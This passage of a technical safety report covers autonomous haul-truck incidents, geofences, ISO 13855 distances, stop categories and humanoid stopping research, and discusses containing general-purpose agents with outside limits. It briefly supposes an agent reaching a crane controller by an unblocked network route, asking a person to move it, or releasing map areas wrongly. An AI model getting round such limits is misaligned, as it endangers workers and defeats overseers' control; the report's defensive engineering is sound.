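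### When detecting a person requires a learned component

These 3D sensors cover the space above the scanner's plane, but they still respond to objects in general. That makes them hard to use for a machine that has to drive up to some objects or push through them, but must never do so with a person. An excavator digs into a pile of rock, a forklift drives its forks under a pallet, and a haul truck should ideally not brake hard for a tumbleweed. An excavator or forklift that stopped for every object would be useless. A builder who cannot keep people out of the area may have to use learned recognition.

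How the machine uses the answer then matters most. Suppose a truck has a conventional radar that stops it for any large object, and a learned camera system that can also stop it. If the camera system misses someone, the radar still works as before. The camera system can only add protection, except that its false alarms may cause needless hard braking. The camera system fits usage level C as long as the risk calculation assumes no risk reduction from it.

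Now suppose the camera can cancel the radar's stop when it recognises a tumbleweed. If it mistakes a crouching surveyor for a tumbleweed, the truck drives on. The camera is therefore part of the safety function at level A1, even if the drawings show it as a convenience feature. A reviewer should look for every signal that lets a learned component shrink a protected area, mute a sensor or release a stop, because each one makes the safety function depend on that component.

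In EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026), Michael Bearman argues for keeping AI out of this role altogether. There are good technical reasons for that position. TR 5469 notes that classifiers often fail silently by giving a wrong but confident answer, and that tiny changes to an image can alter the result. A laser scanner can fail too, but engineers can list most of its failures and design it to stop the machine when they occur. New Equipment Digest cites a 2026 survey in which only 29% of robotics developers felt confident that physical AI systems can make safe, predictable decisions in real conditions. The survey came from QNX, which sells safety-certified software and benefits from such doubts.

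Supporters of learned detection reply that excluding it also has drawbacks. Huang and colleagues call conventional sensors "semantically blind" because they cannot distinguish a trained operator from an intruder, or normal work from someone falling towards the robot. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl et al., 2026) argues that conventional measures often restrict autonomous machines too much. Researchers in Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* project are building a prototype that distinguishes people from other objects and is intended to be safer and more efficient than light barriers.

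Part of this case is about productivity, which does not justify a weaker safety function. The argument about lost protection is better, but the new 3D sensors have weakened it, because a certified sensor that needs no trained network can now detect many of the people a floor-level scanner misses. The argument still holds for recognition itself, but the best clear example of a certified learned detector reaches only SIL 1.

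On that evidence, a site should meet its reliability target with sensors that do not have to recognise anything, and add learned detection that can slow or stop the machine but never clear it to move. For a machine that must drive up to objects with people nearby, the builder can lower the target by making the final approach slower and less forceful. If a person the detector misses would suffer a bruise rather than a crushed leg, a SIL 1 detector may be enough. An excavator bucket cannot be made that gentle, so the site has to keep people out of its reach.

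## Setting boundaries and keeping people apart from machines

Mines and warehouses keep people out of a machine's reach with physical barriers, software boundaries and sensors. A geofence, a boundary set in software, works only while its map matches the site. Several serious incidents began when someone changed only one of them. Geofences can also be used with general-purpose agents, but they limit only where a machine goes, not what the agent does with it there.

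### How a mine controls its autonomous zone

Control starts at the zone's boundary. The 2015 code of practice from Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum recommends that mine designers plan the entry and exit points, signs and perimeter protection. NSW Resources expects a mine to assess its controls on both entering and leaving the zone. A driverless truck that strays out of the zone is at least as dangerous as a car that enters by mistake, because nobody outside expects the truck.

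Western Australia's Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety published a new code for mine roads, *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines* (2026). The code prefers hard barriers such as windrows to cones or bollards for closing off a restricted area. It also favours separate roads for light vehicles, as long as they don't create extra intersections with the haul roads. For most of the detail on autonomous machines, it refers mines back to the 2015 code.

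A driver who wants to enter the zone asks the control room for permission. This rule is weak on its own. In WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 214*, a light vehicle entered a controlled area without the required radio call, and a manned haul truck pushed it backwards about 40 metres down a recently watered ramp. The truck stopped only when the people in the light vehicle reached the truck driver by radio. Nobody was hurt.

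Autonomous mines therefore also rely on the buffer around each manned vehicle, which does not depend on the call. The haulage system places this buffer, sometimes called a safety bubble, using a position signal from a unit in the vehicle. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe a December 2014 case in which a light vehicle's buffer crossed the lane of an empty truck at an intersection. The truck made an emergency stop, and the vehicles came to rest about four metres apart.

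The buffer exists only while the unit is transmitting. In October 2018, a worker restarted a stopped truck and drove it manually up a ramp, into the path of a passing driverless truck. The restarted truck was not yet broadcasting its position, and nothing in the cab warned the driver of the delay. In the 2019 near miss, two trucks moved as operators tried to board them. Staff had deactivated the light vehicles nearby, which removed the buffers holding the trucks still. According to WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), one contributory cause was that staff could override functions designed as critical safety controls.

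The system cannot detect a manned machine that has no unit. At the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales in May 2019, an excavator was clearing material behind three semi-autonomous dozers. A site rule barred manned machines from any strip where a dozer was working, but the excavator reached the end of its earth bank and came up behind an active strip. According to NSW Resources Regulator's *Causal investigation collision between semi autonomous dozer and excavator*, neither the dozers' control system nor their remote operator could locate the excavator. A dozer hit it and stopped five seconds later, when its software detected that the tracks were slipping. The excavator operator was unhurt but needed help to get out because the collision had damaged the ladder.

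International Coal News reported that the mine then gave its excavators a two-stage system. An alarm sounds when a dozer comes close, and the dozer stops automatically if it crosses a second, nearer boundary. Excavator operators can also stop all the dozers from the cab, and anyone who enters the area on foot has to carry a stop device. The automatic stop matters most, since the other measures depend on someone noticing the danger in time.

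### Screens and locked areas

Drivers can misread the screen that shows the trucks' reserved paths, or look at it for too long. In the December 2014 case, the light-vehicle driver was concentrating on the screen, which was mounted between the front seats, away from the driver's view of the road. In June 2019, a light tower dazzled a water-cart driver at an intersection at night. The driver relied on the screen, misjudged where the truck was, and stopped three metres from it. Another water-cart driver saw an approaching truck on the screen and decided there was room for both vehicles. The truck braked, its wheels locked, and the vehicles touched.

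The screen is useful, but these cases suggest it should get little credit in a risk calculation. It also takes drivers' attention at intersections, where they most need to watch the road.

People working in one part of the zone can also lock that area in the software to keep trucks out. Pascoe and colleagues found that the software at Jimblebar reliably kept driverless trucks out of locked areas. But people in light vehicles had to do the locking, and trucks drove into areas left unlocked because someone had forgotten or had not pressed the button properly.

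If someone forgets to close the area, it stays open to the trucks. A fitter's padlock is safer once it is on, because forgetting to remove it leaves the machine stopped. A mine could get closer to this by closing an area automatically whenever a manned vehicle enters and reopening it only when the person responsible confirms that everyone has left. This would reduce production somewhat, since a forgotten confirmation would hold up the trucks.

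### The water-cart collision and other map errors

The clearest example of a map error is a collision at an open-pit mine in Western Australia during a night shift in August 2014. A control-room operator directed a driverless truck to turn right at an intersection and drive a loop that would bring it under an excavator's bucket. The intersection and the loop existed in the control system, but nobody had marked or signposted the intersection on the ground or told the drivers that trucks would be using it.

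A manned water cart was coming the other way. Its driver had a screen for following the truck's path but was not fully aware of where the truck was about to go. The driver tried to steer clear on realising this. The truck detected the cart in its path but could not respond in time at about 40 km/h. The collision caused significant damage to the truck and minor injuries to the driver.

WorkSafe Western Australia listed inadequate change management as a contributory cause, in how the mine planned and assigned roads in the control system. The truck followed a valid route and its sensors detected the cart. Better sensors might have reduced the force of the impact, but a sign at the intersection would have warned the driver before the truck turned. The 2015 code, published the following year, lists failure to turn a virtual intersection into a real one and failure to update survey plans as risks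 of autonomous mining.

In May 2018, an autonomous drill rig at another open pit drove across a line of cones into an area where people were operating a manned drill. Staff had updated the rig's software boundary so that it could move to a new part of the drilling area, but they got the boundary wrong. The cones marked the correct limit. Workers saw the rig behind the manned drill and called the control room, which stopped it about 15 metres away.

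A geofence therefore depends on its map, the people who update it, and the order in which they make changes. When a mine opens an area to driverless machines, it should put up the signs and barriers first and release the area in the software last. When it hands an area back to people, it should close the area in the software, confirm that the machines have left, and only then move the barriers. If someone is interrupted halfway through either sequence, the area stays closed to the machines.

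A reviewer can test this fairly easily by driving along the boundary with a positioning unit and comparing the recorded track with the map. The reviewer can also pick several recent map changes from the log and ask who inspected the ground before each release. The second check is probably more revealing, because a correct boundary today is little evidence that next week's change will be correct.

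### How far a truck travels before it stops

A buffer must be longer than the distance a truck needs to stop. The Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety code gives a formula for this distance in metres:

distance = delay × speed ÷ 3.6 + speed² ÷ (254 × (friction + grade ÷ 100))

Speed is in km/h. The delay, in seconds, is the time between the hazard coming into view and the brakes taking full effect. The friction coefficient measures the grip between tyre and road, and the grade is a percentage that is negative downhill.

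For a truck at 40 km/h on a level road with a friction coefficient of 0.3, the braking part is:

40² ÷ (254 × 0.3) = 21 m

If rain or overwatering halves the grip to 0.15, the braking distance doubles:

40² ÷ (254 × 0.15) = 42 m

The truck also keeps moving before the brakes act. The code uses a combined delay of two seconds as an example, which adds 22 m at this speed. A driverless truck may react faster than a person, but its brakes still take time to engage.

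The next table adds a 10% downhill ramp, the steepest sustained grade generally considered safe under the code. All figures are for 40 km/h.

| Friction coefficient | Level road: braking only | Level road: with 2 s delay | 10% downhill: braking only | 10% downhill: with 2 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 (good, dry road) | 13 m | 36 m | 17 m | 39 m |
| 0.3 | 21 m | 43 m | 31 m | 54 m |
| 0.15 | 42 m | 64 m | 126 m | 148 m |

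On the ramp, halving the grip makes the braking distance four times as long, because gravity cancels most of the remaining grip. At a coefficient of 0.1, the truck could not stop there. A 50-metre buffer would be enough on the level road at a coefficient of 0.3 but far too short on the slippery ramp.

The code requires the separation distance to exceed the measured stopping distance of the worst vehicle in the worst conditions, fully laden on a slippery downhill road. A mine can meet this requirement by setting a very long buffer or by lowering the speed when the road is wet. Lowering the speed to 20 km/h cuts the total stopping distance on the slippery ramp from 148 m to 43 m. But this works only if a person or system notices in time that the road is wet, which did not happen at Jimblebar in 2019.

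These distances assume that the other vehicle is standing still. If a light vehicle is driving towards the truck, it needs its own stopping distance as well. Water carts are a particular problem because they make the road slippery where they work.

### Fences, light curtains and scanner zones

Warehouses can use simpler boundaries because they have walls, level floors and smaller machines. The simplest is the fence around a storage grid, which needs only a switch that reliably detects an open gate, not a map or each worker's position. Its weak point is maintenance, when people have to go inside and the system must not restart until they have all come out.

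A light curtain does a similar job where a gate would block goods passing through an opening. The builder then needs a way to let pallets through but not people. A scanner on a mobile robot has a protective zone that moves with the robot, so an outdated floor plan cannot put the zone in the wrong place. The robot usually switches to a longer zone as it speeds up.

To position a curtain or scanner, engineers use ISO 13855. The 2010 edition had this general formula:

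S = K × T + C

S is the minimum distance from the hazard, K is the speed at which a person approaches, T is the total time the system takes to stop, and C is an allowance for how far someone can reach before the sensor responds. For a walking person, K is 1,600 mm per second. If a robot arm takes 1.1 seconds to stop:

S = 1,600 × 1.1 + C = 1,760 mm + C

The allowance, C, depends on the sensor. A scanner with its beam 200 mm above the floor detects legs, so someone can lean well past the edge of its zone before it detects them. C is then 1,200 − 0.4 × 200 = 1,120 mm, and the scanner's zone has to begin about 2.9 m from the arm. An upright light curtain that detects objects 30 mm wide would detect the hand itself, so its allowance is only 8 × (30 − 14) = 128 mm and the total distance is about 1.9 m.

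The current edition, published in November 2024, has a slightly different formula, which Drives and Controls' *Safety standard EN ISO 13855* gives as:

S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z

D_DS is the reach allowance for the protective device, much like the old C, and Z is a supplement for factors such as measurement error. S must be at least 100 mm. The 1,760 mm in the example stays the same, but an engineer who reuses an old calculation needs to check the allowance and decide whether a supplement applies.

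For mobile robots, a more important change is that the calculation must now include any movement of the danger point after the person triggers the safeguard, according to *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a page from the safety equipment maker Pilz. Suppose the arm sits on a base driving towards the person at 1 m/s. In 1.1 seconds, the base travels about 0.55 m if it brakes evenly throughout, or nearly 1.1 m if most of that time passes before the brakes act. The scanner zone would then have to reach 3.4 to 4.0 m instead of 2.9 m.

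The formula also assumes that people walk. Someone running at 3 m/s would cover 3.3 m before the robot stopped, which is more than the full 2.9 m. A site where people may run, such as a loading dock near a shift change, needs a physical barrier or a slower robot.

### What a geofence does for a general-purpose agent

A geofence relies only on a machine's position, so it can limit a VLA-controlled machine as well as a programmed one. The controller that enforces it must be separate from the agent and able to stop the machine. As with the haul truck, the boundary must allow for the machine's stopping distance.

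The agent must also be unable to change the boundary. This is easy to overlook when a language-model agent does the work of a dispatcher or control-room operator, because those jobs include creating roads and releasing areas. An agent with those powers could take seconds to release a loop that nobody has marked on the ground, which could lead to a repeat of the water-cart collision. It could also unlock an area because it took a message to mean that the work there was finished. The agent can propose map changes, but a person who has inspected the area should release them. Only the person who locked an area should be able to unlock it.

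A boundary prevents less harm from a general-purpose agent than from a haul truck, even if the boundary is correct and the agent cannot change it. Inside its zone, a haul truck drives, waits, loads and dumps, so restricting where it goes controls most of the danger. A mobile robot with an arm could stay inside a storeroom and still pull a shelf over, open a valve or put a hot pan on a pile of cardboard.

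A machine can also drop or throw objects out of the zone while staying inside it. The distances in ISO 13855 don't protect people from ejected solids or fluids, or from parts that fall when something breaks, according to the standard's catalogue entry, *Safety of machinery* (Institute for Standardization of Serbia, 2024). Suppose an arm is moving a metal part horizontally at 2 m/s, 1.5 m above the floor, and the gripper opens. The part takes 0.55 seconds to fall and lands about 1.1 m away. At 5 m/s it would land about 2.8 m away, and it could slide or bounce further. For a programmed arm, engineers can work out where it might drop something and put a screen there. If an agent chooses the path, they have to assume a release at top speed in any direction, including upwards, which could carry the part further.

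A geofence does not block commands that an agent sends to equipment elsewhere. For example, a geofence around the server running a language-model agent would not stop the agent from starting a pump at the other end of the site. The 2015 Western Australian code has a similar gap because it does not apply to remote operations centres, where an agent that dispatches trucks might well run.

### Limits on energy, commands, tools and materials

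Builders can set other limits to cover some of what a geofence leaves out, again with something outside the learned part to enforce them.

| Limit | What can enforce it outside the agent | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Locked isolator, pressure regulator, motor with limited power | Harm from hot, sharp or toxic objects |
| Commands | Conventional gateway with a fixed list, value ranges and conditions | A permitted command at the wrong moment |
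| Software tools | Network separation and restricted accounts | Misuse of any tool the agent has |
| Materials | Locked stores, fixed dispensers, weight sensors | Dangerous objects that people leave within reach |

Energy limits are the most dependable, because a machine without energy cannot carry out any command. Mines already have a procedure for cutting off energy during maintenance. Under the 2026 code, workers identify every energy source, isolate it, fit a padlock and tag, release any stored energy, and try to start the machine to confirm the isolation works. The NSW Resources Regulator also lists isolation as a critical control.

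Cutting off all energy also stops the work, so a machine in operation needs a partial limit. A smaller motor or a pressure regulator can cap the force. Limiting speed is especially useful because impact energy rises with the square of speed, so an arm at half speed hits with a quarter of the energy. A speed setting in a file that the agent can edit does not count as an outside limit. Some machines are still dangerous with the power off. A raised truck tray still holds energy when the engine is off, and the code requires a physical restraint before anyone inspects it in that position. A robot arm holding a load above a walkway is dangerous for the same reason.

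Limits on commands suit language-model agents. A gateway, a small conventional program between the agent and the plant, passes on only the commands on an approved list. It can also check values and conditions. For example, it might let the agent open either of two valves but not both at once, or block it from starting a mixer more than three times an hour. Engineers can test these rules with ordinary software methods because the gateway contains no learned component. If a rule protects people from serious harm, the gateway becomes part of a safety function and must meet the safety grade required for that function.

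But the gateway depends on its data, just as a geofence depends on its map. A rule that forbids starting the mixer while its lid is open fails if the lid switch is stuck. The rule is even less reliable if the gateway gets the lid's status from a maintenance record that someone has to update. Sensors wired directly to the equipment are better, though they can't cover every condition that matters.

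Limits on software tools are easy to enforce when each tool does one narrow thing. If the agent's account can read temperatures but has no permission to write to the crane controller, the agent cannot move the crane through that account. General tools make this protection much weaker. An agent that can run its own code on the plant network might reach the crane controller by a route nobody thought to block, and an agent that can send messages might ask a person to move the crane. For equipment that could kill someone, the builder should not connect the agent and the controller by any network, even if the agent's permissions already forbid it from using such a connection.

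Materials are the hardest to limit. A weight sensor can stop an arm from lifting more than 5 kg, a locked cabinet can keep solvents away from it, and a dispenser can release one measured dose at a time, all without recognising anything. But once a bottle is on the bench, the machine has to identify its contents from a label or a camera image, which usually takes a learned component with the same weaknesses as a learned person detector. A site can limit materials fairly well where they enter the work area, but only if people also keep their own bottles, blades and hot drinks out of the area.

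## Stopping, losing communications and restarting

Geofences, laser scanners and runtime monitors all protect people by stopping the machine. Engineers can do this reliably when a stopped machine is harmless. Restarting has caused more trouble in driverless mines, where trucks have started again by themselves while people nearby believed they were out of action. Walking robots are harder to stop safely because they fall over without power, and a general-purpose agent may be halfway through a job that is dangerous to interrupt.

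### Three ways to stop a machine

EN 60204-1, the European standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories.

| Stop category | What the control system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts the power at once | A saw with a mechanical brake |
| 1 | Brakes the machine under power, then cuts the power | A fast robot arm |
| 2 | Brakes the machine under power and leaves the power on | An arm that pauses between two welds |

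A category 0 stop depends on the fewest parts. Two switches can cut the power, and no software has to work after they open. But nothing controls the machine while it slows down, so a fast arm may swing further than expected. A category 1 stop keeps the arm on its path as long as the drive still works. Builders usually add a timer that cuts the power after a set period, even if the arm is still moving. A category 2 stop allows a quick restart, but the motor still has power, so a fault or a stray command can move the machine. An emergency stop therefore has to be category 0 or 1.

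A person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a button, while a sensor such as a light curtain triggers a protective stop automatically when it detects someone. In the robot cell that Ding and colleagues built at Siemens, the light curtain is the main protection and the emergency stop is a supplement. ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, also treats them as a supplement. An emergency stop helps only if somebody notices the danger and presses the button in time.

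### What happens when the signal disappears

A stop command sent by radio won't arrive if the radio has failed. Builders solve this with a watchdog, a timer in the receiver that restarts whenever a valid message arrives. If the timer runs out, the receiver stops the machine, so a dead radio, a cut cable or a crashed controller has the same result as a stop command. PROFIsafe, the protocol in the Siemens cell, also gives each message a sequence number and a checksum, so an old or corrupted message does not reset the timer.

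The length of the timer is a compromise. The Siemens cell allows up to 192 milliseconds, during which a robot walking at 1 m/s would cover 19 cm. A haul truck at 40 km/h with a two-second timer would travel 22 m before it began to brake. A shorter timer reduces that distance but causes more needless stops when the signal fades briefly. Those stops carry risks too, since trucks at Jimblebar sometimes slid on wet roads after losing their connection.

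The 2015 code from Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum recommends that an autonomous operation be at least as safe as a manned one, even when it loses contact with its main control system. In practice, this means an autonomous truck must carry its own obstacle detection and braking logic, because the control room can't stop it once contact is lost.

### The rule against automatic restart

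Under ISO 13850 and EN 60204-1, a machine must not restart just because the reason for the stop is gone. In the Siemens cell, the safety controller holds the stop until an operator clears the light curtain or releases the button, and then acknowledges the stop on a control panel.

A driverless mine cannot require a person to reset a truck after every stop. Trucks give way to light vehicles and to each other many times a shift, and the mine would move very little rock if each of these stops needed a reset. Some stops therefore end automatically when the road is clear, while others need a person to restart the truck. The truck looks much the same from the roadside in both cases.

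The value of a manual reset also depends on the person's reason for pressing it. The Queensland Coal Mines Inspectorate's *Incident periodical* (2023) criticises underground mines for repeatedly resetting tripped power supplies and fans over days or weeks without looking for the root cause. It asks mines to decide in advance how many trips to accept before investigating. A site with a learned agent needs a similar limit, because an operator who has cleared the same stop eight times in a shift is unlikely to inspect the area properly before clearing it again.

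### Two trucks that moved as workers tried to board

The near miss in Significant Incident Report No. 286 shows how a self-clearing stop can deceive trained staff. DMIRS's *Near miss following unplanned movement of autonomous haul trucks during recovery operations* (2021), the full report from the Western Australian mining regulator of the time, gives this sequence:

1. A trailer that provided wireless coverage failed, and several vehicles in the area lost their connection.
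2. The haulage system kept a safety buffer around those vehicles. Two driverless trucks stopped because of the buffers, although their own connections still worked.
3. Staff believed that the trucks had lost communications too and could not resume driving. They sent two operators to recover the trucks by hand, and gave instructions to deactivate the other vehicles in the area.
4. When someone deactivated the last vehicle that had lost its connection, its buffer disappeared. The trucks went back to their last command, sounded their horns twice and drove forward while the operators were trying to board.
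5. One operator got into the cab and took control. The other moved out of the way as the second truck drove past.

Every one of these decisions would have been harmless if the trucks had really been offline.

The trucks were in "exception" mode. Haight and Burgess-Limerick explain that a truck in this mode applies all its brakes. The trucks were therefore stopped, but the haulage system still controlled them, and DMIRS classes trucks in this mode as unsafe to approach. The operators should have made sure that the trucks were "suspended" before approaching them. Each truck had lights that showed its mode, but the operators did not check the lights. Earlier communication problems may have made the operators less alert to the danger. The trucks also could not detect a person about to board.

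The horns gave both operators just enough warning, but someone on the ladder or beside a wheel might not have escaped. DMIRS told mines to define the states in which people may approach a truck and to make those states recognisable in the field. It also told them to consider moving stranded trucks by remote control, so that nobody would need to board them. Another option is a lockable switch at the foot of the ladder that takes the truck out of autonomous operation. An operator could then make the truck safe without interpreting its lights or knowing why it stopped.

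### Collisions after communications returned

On 11 February 2019, a driverless truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek iron ore mine in Western Australia reversed into a parked one at low speed. No people or manned vehicles were involved. Elizabeth Gaines, then the company's chief executive, said the collision was "not the result of any failure of the autonomous system", as Burton reported for Reuters.

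Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote a fuller account from The West Australian newspaper. The truck was reversing when it lost its Wi-Fi connection and stopped. When the connection came back, the truck's lidar detected the parked truck behind it, and it stayed where it was. Then it reversed into the parked truck. *Not so autonomous*, a report on Mining.com, also links the collision to a Wi-Fi dropout. However, the newspaper named no sources, and the regulator's short public summary confirms only that one truck reversed into another. If the fuller account is right, the most worrying detail is that the truck had already detected the obstacle. Haight and Burgess-Limerick conclude that some kind of communications error occurred, and point out that the parked truck could have been an occupied light vehicle.

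A similar accident in Queensland in August 2023 came closer to injuring someone. Communications failed on a circuit where driverless trucks were working with a manned excavator. The excavator operator lowered the bucket to the ground and left the cab. While the operator was returning, communications resumed, and a truck that had been waiting to load began to reverse towards the excavator. The operator could not move the boom away in time, and the truck damaged one of the boom's hydraulic cylinders. Nobody was hurt. Australia's Mining Monthly's *Implications of an autonomous truck incident* identifies the mine as Goonyella.

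Jacques le Roux, the state's chief inspector of coal mines, told Australia's Mining Monthly that the equipment had no defects. Jason Hill, a safety representative of the mining union, called the accident "a failure in safety systems". Both can be right if the truck was designed to carry on when the network came back. It would then have done what its builders intended, and the failure would be systematic.

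In both accounts, the network's return acted as a start command that nobody had given. The Queensland inspectorate asks mines whether an alarm sounds before trucks start up after an outage, and whether the control room must first speak to every operator on the circuit. It also suggests a function that detects when the excavator's seat is empty. Hill wanted a stricter rule, that no vehicle should run while a worker is on the ground in the area. That could stop a fleet many times a day in normal production. After an outage, though, the trucks are already stopped, so keeping them there until everyone has reported in would add only a few minutes.

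### When a stopped machine is safe to approach

All three events involved a paused machine, meaning one that is held still by some condition and will move when that condition ends. A machine is safe to approach only if the person beside it controls whether it can move. A reviewer can check whether a machine is only paused by asking what could start it at that moment. If a returning signal, a departing vehicle or a new job from dispatch could start it, it is only paused.

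A truck can still move with nobody controlling it after its automation is turned off. Haight and Burgess-Limerick describe a truck that climbed onto the bank at the edge of a haul road in 2014. A worker calibrating it in the cab had apparently switched it to manual 15 seconds earlier without noticing, so nobody was driving. In 2018, a worker manually drove an autonomous truck a short distance and parked it with the automation off, but no brake was holding it, and it rolled forward into a light vehicle.

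During maintenance, the fitter's padlock on the isolator keeps the machine from restarting when the signal returns. Rescue teams need a quicker safeguard. The 2015 code recommends emergency procedures that shut down the machines and isolate all or part of the autonomous area. It also recommends that someone from the autonomous mining team brief the rescuers and, where necessary, escort them in.

A general-purpose agent can pause for more reasons than a truck can. It may be waiting for a temperature to fall, a timer to end or a colleague to answer a message, and it may act within seconds once that happens. The machine is no safer to approach when the agent reports that it has finished, because anyone with access can give the agent another task. The site should therefore use a switch or padlock to make the machine safe, and treat the agent's status message only as information about the job.

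### A walking robot that needs power to stay safe

Cutting the power makes a haul truck or conveyor harmless, at least on level ground. Ding and colleagues call such machines fail-passive. They chose the Unitree G1, a two-legged humanoid robot, which is not fail-passive because it falls over if it loses power in mid-step. It can stand still safely only while its balancing software keeps adjusting its joints.

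Their cell measures about 3 m by 1.5 m. The robot walks between two stations along a conveyor, where it picks up and puts down a one-inch cube. The conveyor closes off most of the cell, and a light curtain guards the open side. A stop passes through this chain:

1. The light curtain detects a person, or someone presses the emergency stop.
2. A safety-rated input module passes the signal to a safety-rated controller.
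3. The controller sends a stop message to the robot by PROFIsafe over Wi-Fi.
4. Control software on the robot's own computer receives the message.
5. The balancing controller brings the robot to a standing halt.

Conventional equipment handles every step until the message leaves the safety controller, and established methods can estimate how often that equipment fails. In an ordinary machine, two switches would then cut the power as the last step, and engineers have failure rates for those too. Nobody has failure rates for the robot's computer or its balancing controller.

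The time budget is just as lopsided.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain responds | 11 ms |
| Input module | 4–10 ms |
| Safety controller | 15–40 ms |
| Wireless message | 30–39 ms normally, 192 ms at most |
| Robot's computer receives it | 5–20 ms |
| Robot comes to a halt | 300–1,000 ms |

Ding and colleagues put the worst-case stopping time at about 1.1 seconds, including up to 1.0 second for the robot itself to stop. That total assumes the normal wireless message delay. If the message arrives just before the watchdog times out, the total is nearer 1.3 seconds, and a person walking towards the robot covers another 25 cm in the extra time. The longer time is safer to use when positioning the light curtain.

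A walking robot that stops too abruptly can lose its balance and fall, so the fastest stop is not always the safest. The robot can slow down quickly when both feet are on the ground, but if one foot is in the air, it has to finish the step first. The stopping time therefore depends on when in the stride the command arrives, and the safety distance has to allow for the longest stopping time.

The researchers tested the loss of communications three times in each of four ways: switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting an antenna, unplugging the network cable and stopping the safety controller. In all 12 trials the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds and did not fall. This is good evidence that the watchdog works. It is much weaker evidence about the balancing controller, because 12 trials without a fall would still be fairly likely if the robot fell in one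 of every ten stops. At 95% confidence, the trials rule out only fall rates above about 22%. The test plan also included people interrupting the light curtain while the robot walked, picked up the cube or put it down, but the paper leaves the stopping-distance and reliability results to a later study.

Ding and colleagues decline to claim PL e or SIL 3 for the complete system, even though the parts outside the robot can reach those grades. They tentatively compare the halt to a category 1 stop, without settling on a category. Category 2 seems a closer fit, because the robot keeps its power on while it stands. That would be a problem for the emergency stop, which has to be category 0 or 1. A robot that could lower itself into a stable crouch and then switch off would come closer to category 1, and would no longer need its software to stay upright.

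### Predicting whether the robot can still stop

If some moments are bad for stopping, it would help to recognise them in advance. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), who included three of the Siemens researchers, trained a neural network to do this for the same model of robot in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*.

They recorded the robot's posture and movement at many points while it picked up, carried and put down an object. From each point, they started a simulated stop meant to bring the robot to an upright stance with its arms in a default position. If the robot got there without a fall or a collision, they labelled the starting point safe. The network learned to predict the label from the robot's state. In use, it could trigger a stop before the robot reaches a state from which it can no longer stop safely.

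On recordings from the real robot, the network recognised 94.1% of the unsafe states but wrongly classified 30.0% of the safe ones as unsafe. The test covered only five runs of the task, and the labels apparently still came from simulated stops. In simulation, the network's accuracy on unsafe states fell from 88.8% to 74.7% on floors with more grip, where the robot tended to trip when it braked hard.

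The risk was highest while the robot was picking up or putting down the object. In most of the simulated unsafe stops, the robot's legs were at rest and its upper body hit something while moving into the default stance. The stopping routine had no information about the surroundings. For this task, the main danger came from ending every stop in the same posture. Leaving the arms where they were might have avoided many of the collisions.

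Sun and colleagues' claim that the monitor can meet the requirements of SIL 2 doesn't hold up. They base it on a stricter setting that recognised over 99% of unsafe states, but that figure comes from simulation, and at that setting the monitor accepted only 62% of safe states. A SIL would also have to cover the robot's computer and its balancing controller. Even if only the miss rate mattered, the 5.9% on the real robot's recordings would be too high for SIL 2. Ding and colleagues are more careful, and say that the same monitor cannot by itself supply the evidence for a certificate.

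*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) adds a second option for when the robot can't stop upright. When the stop command arrives, two learned estimators predict whether an upright stop is still possible. If both have predicted that it is for the last five readings (a tenth of a second), the robot tries to stop upright. Otherwise it switches its joints to a damped mode and sinks to the ground.

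The upright stop worked in 96.4% of 179,650 simulated trials that began from unfamiliar movements, but it was much less reliable above 2 to 3 m/s. In a separate simulated test with more familiar movements, the estimators wrongly approved 31 of the 797 upright stops that would have ended in a fall (3.89%) and rejected 1,491 that would have succeeded. Always trying to stop upright would have caused 797 falls in that test, while following the estimators would have caused 2,288, nearly all of them in the damped mode. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much gentler a damped fall is, and Long and colleagues did not try to design a good damped fall.

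They also ran 150 trials on a real robot with five movements of increasing difficulty. Stops failed in 28 of 30 trials of the hardest movement, about half the trials of the second hardest, and 1 to 3 of 30 for each of the three easier ones. The researchers had not recorded the robot's posture, so they inferred the falls from the estimators' own readings, which makes the trials a weak check on those estimators. A controlled fall is a safe state only if nobody is within reach of the falling robot, so people have to stay further away than its height.

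### The draft standard for robots that balance

According to a proposal for a new standard, circulated by the British trade association MTA, ISO 3691-4 on driverless trucks excludes these machines and ISO 10218 on industrial robots does not deal with the risks of robots moving around. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial mobile robots, on wheels or legs, that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power.

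The document was a working draft in June 2025, according to ISS's *ISO/WD 25785-1* (2025), an entry in the Serbian standards catalogue. A parallel project to adopt it as a European standard began in January 2026, according to the German standards institute DIN. By mid-2026, ISO listed the document as a committee draft under consultation. It still has to pass further votes and can change substantially, so nobody can certify a robot to it yet.

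The draft scope excludes underground use, explosive atmospheres and dangerous loads such as acids or molten metal, so even the finished standard would not cover a humanoid that works in an underground mine or carries dangerous chemicals. Part 1 covers only the robot itself. ISO plans to develop a separate second part on installing the robot for a particular job.

### A safe state for each phase of a task

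Machines that stay upright can also be dangerous to stop. A gripper that opens when it loses power drops its load. A vehicle on a slope needs a brake that holds without power. In a chemical reactor, heat can build up if the stirrer stops just after someone has added a reagent. Underground coal mines deal with the problem regularly, because people have to leave a working area when its ventilation fails. In August 2023, Queensland's mines reported 42 unplanned withdrawals of this general kind. Power loss caused 38 of them, and half of those involved auxiliary fans.

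The designer therefore has to divide the task into phases and ask, for each phase, what happens if the power fails, what happens if the machine freezes with its power on, and whether it would be safer to finish the current step or reverse it. The answers determine the safe state, the stop category and the equipment that has to keep working afterwards.

Take a mobile robot with an arm that carries a bottle of reagent to a heated reactor and pours it in.

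| Phase | Danger in cutting all power | Safe state | What must keep working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving with an empty gripper | Little on a level floor | Standstill, brakes on | Nothing |
| Carrying the bottle | The arm sinks or the gripper opens | Standstill, arm locked, gripper closed | Nothing, if springs hold the brakes and gripper |
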